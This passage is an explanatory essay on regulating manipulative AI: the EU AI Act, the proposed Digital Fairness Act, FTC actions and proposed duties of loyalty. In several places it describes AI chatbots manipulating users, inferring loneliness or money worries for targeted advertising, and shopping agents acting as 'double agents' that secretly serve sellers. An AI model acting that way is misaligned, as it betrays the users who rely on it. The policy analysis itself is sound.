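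The requirement of significant harm excludes most of the cases that matter for markets as a whole. If a chatbot costs ten million people a dollar each, it has distorted a market without seriously harming anyone. The Act's preamble allows for harm that builds up over time, which could help a person who loses a little every day. But under the same preamble, ordinary lawful advertising is not in itself harmful manipulation. The ban is also easier to apply to a single bad decision than to a taste that forms over a year.

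### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission proposed broader rules, the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), on 11 November 2026. The act would replace a 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices, which predates in-app purchases and influencer marketing, with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. The European Parliament and the member states' governments still have to negotiate it before it can become law. Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Digitalregeln*, a collection of expert comments, give a timetable under which it would bind companies fully by 2030 at the latest.

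The proposal would forbid traders from running online interfaces in ways likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, and would ban ten specific tricks, such as fake notifications, in all circumstances. Unlike the AI Act's ban, the general rule doesn't require significant harm. Using a service for longer could count as a commercial decision, so the law could apply to a company that manipulates people into staying, even if they buy nothing.

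The proposal is weaker on personalised advertising and prices. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the Commission's impact assessment favoured a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits people's vulnerabilities, but the proposal doesn't contain one. Instead, it would bar companies from aiming such advertising at people they know to be minors, or basing it on sensitive data such as health records. These limits might not cover advertising based on an adult's loneliness or money worries, even if a chatbot had inferred them from conversation. The limits on personalised prices would protect only people the seller knows to be minors or vulnerable.

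Companies would also have to let users switch off addictive features, such as autoplay and some kinds of AI interaction. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), who works for the campaign group European Digital Rights, objects in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that this leaves people to protect themselves. The Commission considered having these features off by default but rejected the idea, partly because it would disrupt business models. Yet among respondents to its consultation who supported action on addictive design, 58 per cent wanted such features off until a user chose them. Her objection is strong, because a person who already has trouble closing an app may also put off looking for the switch.

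The rules on shopping agents are newer. According to Dolejš, in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, users would have to choose, before first using an agent, how much freedom to give it. They could approve every contract, approve only certain kinds (such as those above a set price), or let the agent buy without asking. Companies would also have to disclose information meant to stop agents from becoming "double agents" that secretly serve a seller. Christoph Busch, a law professor whose research the Commission drew on, welcomes these rules because they fill a gap in existing law. But a user who approves every purchase still can't see the products her agent rejected. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, leave open whether the proposal protects people well enough from AI agents and personalised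 prices.

The Commission could fine companies up to 6 per cent of their worldwide turnover. For the company with the $100 blender, that is up to $6 for each one it sells in a year, compared with the $4 it gains by choosing persuasion. If it manipulated every customer, the fine would deter it only if it had more than a two-in-three chance of paying. If it manipulated one customer in ten, a chance of about one in fifteen would be enough, because the fine would still depend on all its sales. Large companies with many honest products therefore have the most to lose. Xinhua's *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers* (2026) reports the Commission's estimate that its measures could save consumers up to €13.7 billion a year, or about €30 for each person in the EU. The estimate includes the value of lost time.

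### American law and duties of loyalty

The United States has no general ban on manipulative AI. Its main consumer-protection agency, the Federal Trade Commission, can act against deceptive or unfair business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. The agency's early cases against AI companies mostly concerned false claims. In one, DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 after advertising its chatbot as a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it worked as well as a human lawyer.

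The agency has also examined how companies keep customers. In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle claims that it had signed people up for Prime without their consent and made it hard to cancel. The same month, the agency ordered seven companies that offer AI companions, including OpenAI and Character.AI, to explain how they earn money from engagement and how they test for harm to children. Such orders are not accusations, but they can produce internal evidence that outsiders lack.

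Legal standards of deception and unfairness are poorly suited to products that shape what people want. If a companion app tells a woman nothing false and she is happy with the result, it hasn't deceived her, and any injury is hard to identify. State laws and the lawsuits over addictive design avoid part of this difficulty by focusing on particular features. Since January 2026, for example, California has required companion chatbot operators to give users they know are minors a reminder every three hours to take a break.

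A duty of loyalty would regulate an assistant's relationship with its user rather than the content of what it says. Lawyers and financial advisers already owe their clients such a duty. Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog (2021) proposed that companies should owe a similar duty to people who trust them with their data, and should not use the data against those people's best interests. An assistant with this duty could not choose which running shoes to recommend based on how much they earned its owner, even if it said nothing false about them. In the blender example, the company could still try to persuade people, but it could not pay their own adviser to persuade them.

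Lina Khan and David Pozen (2019) doubted that duties to users would work for companies funded by advertising, because their directors also owe duties to shareholders, who profit when users stay longer and buy more. This objection is strongest for a free service funded by sellers and much weaker for an assistant funded entirely by user subscriptions. American regulators have also hesitated. In 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees investment firms, proposed requiring brokers and advisers who use predictive technology to remove or neutralise any conflict that puts their own interests ahead of investors'. It withdrew the proposal in June 2025.

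Even a strict duty of loyalty would leave an assistant's owner to decide what the user's interests are. This is easy when the user wants running shoes and the owner's conflict of interest is a sales commission, but harder when she asks the assistant to keep her company every evening, because a loyal assistant might have to suggest that she go out.
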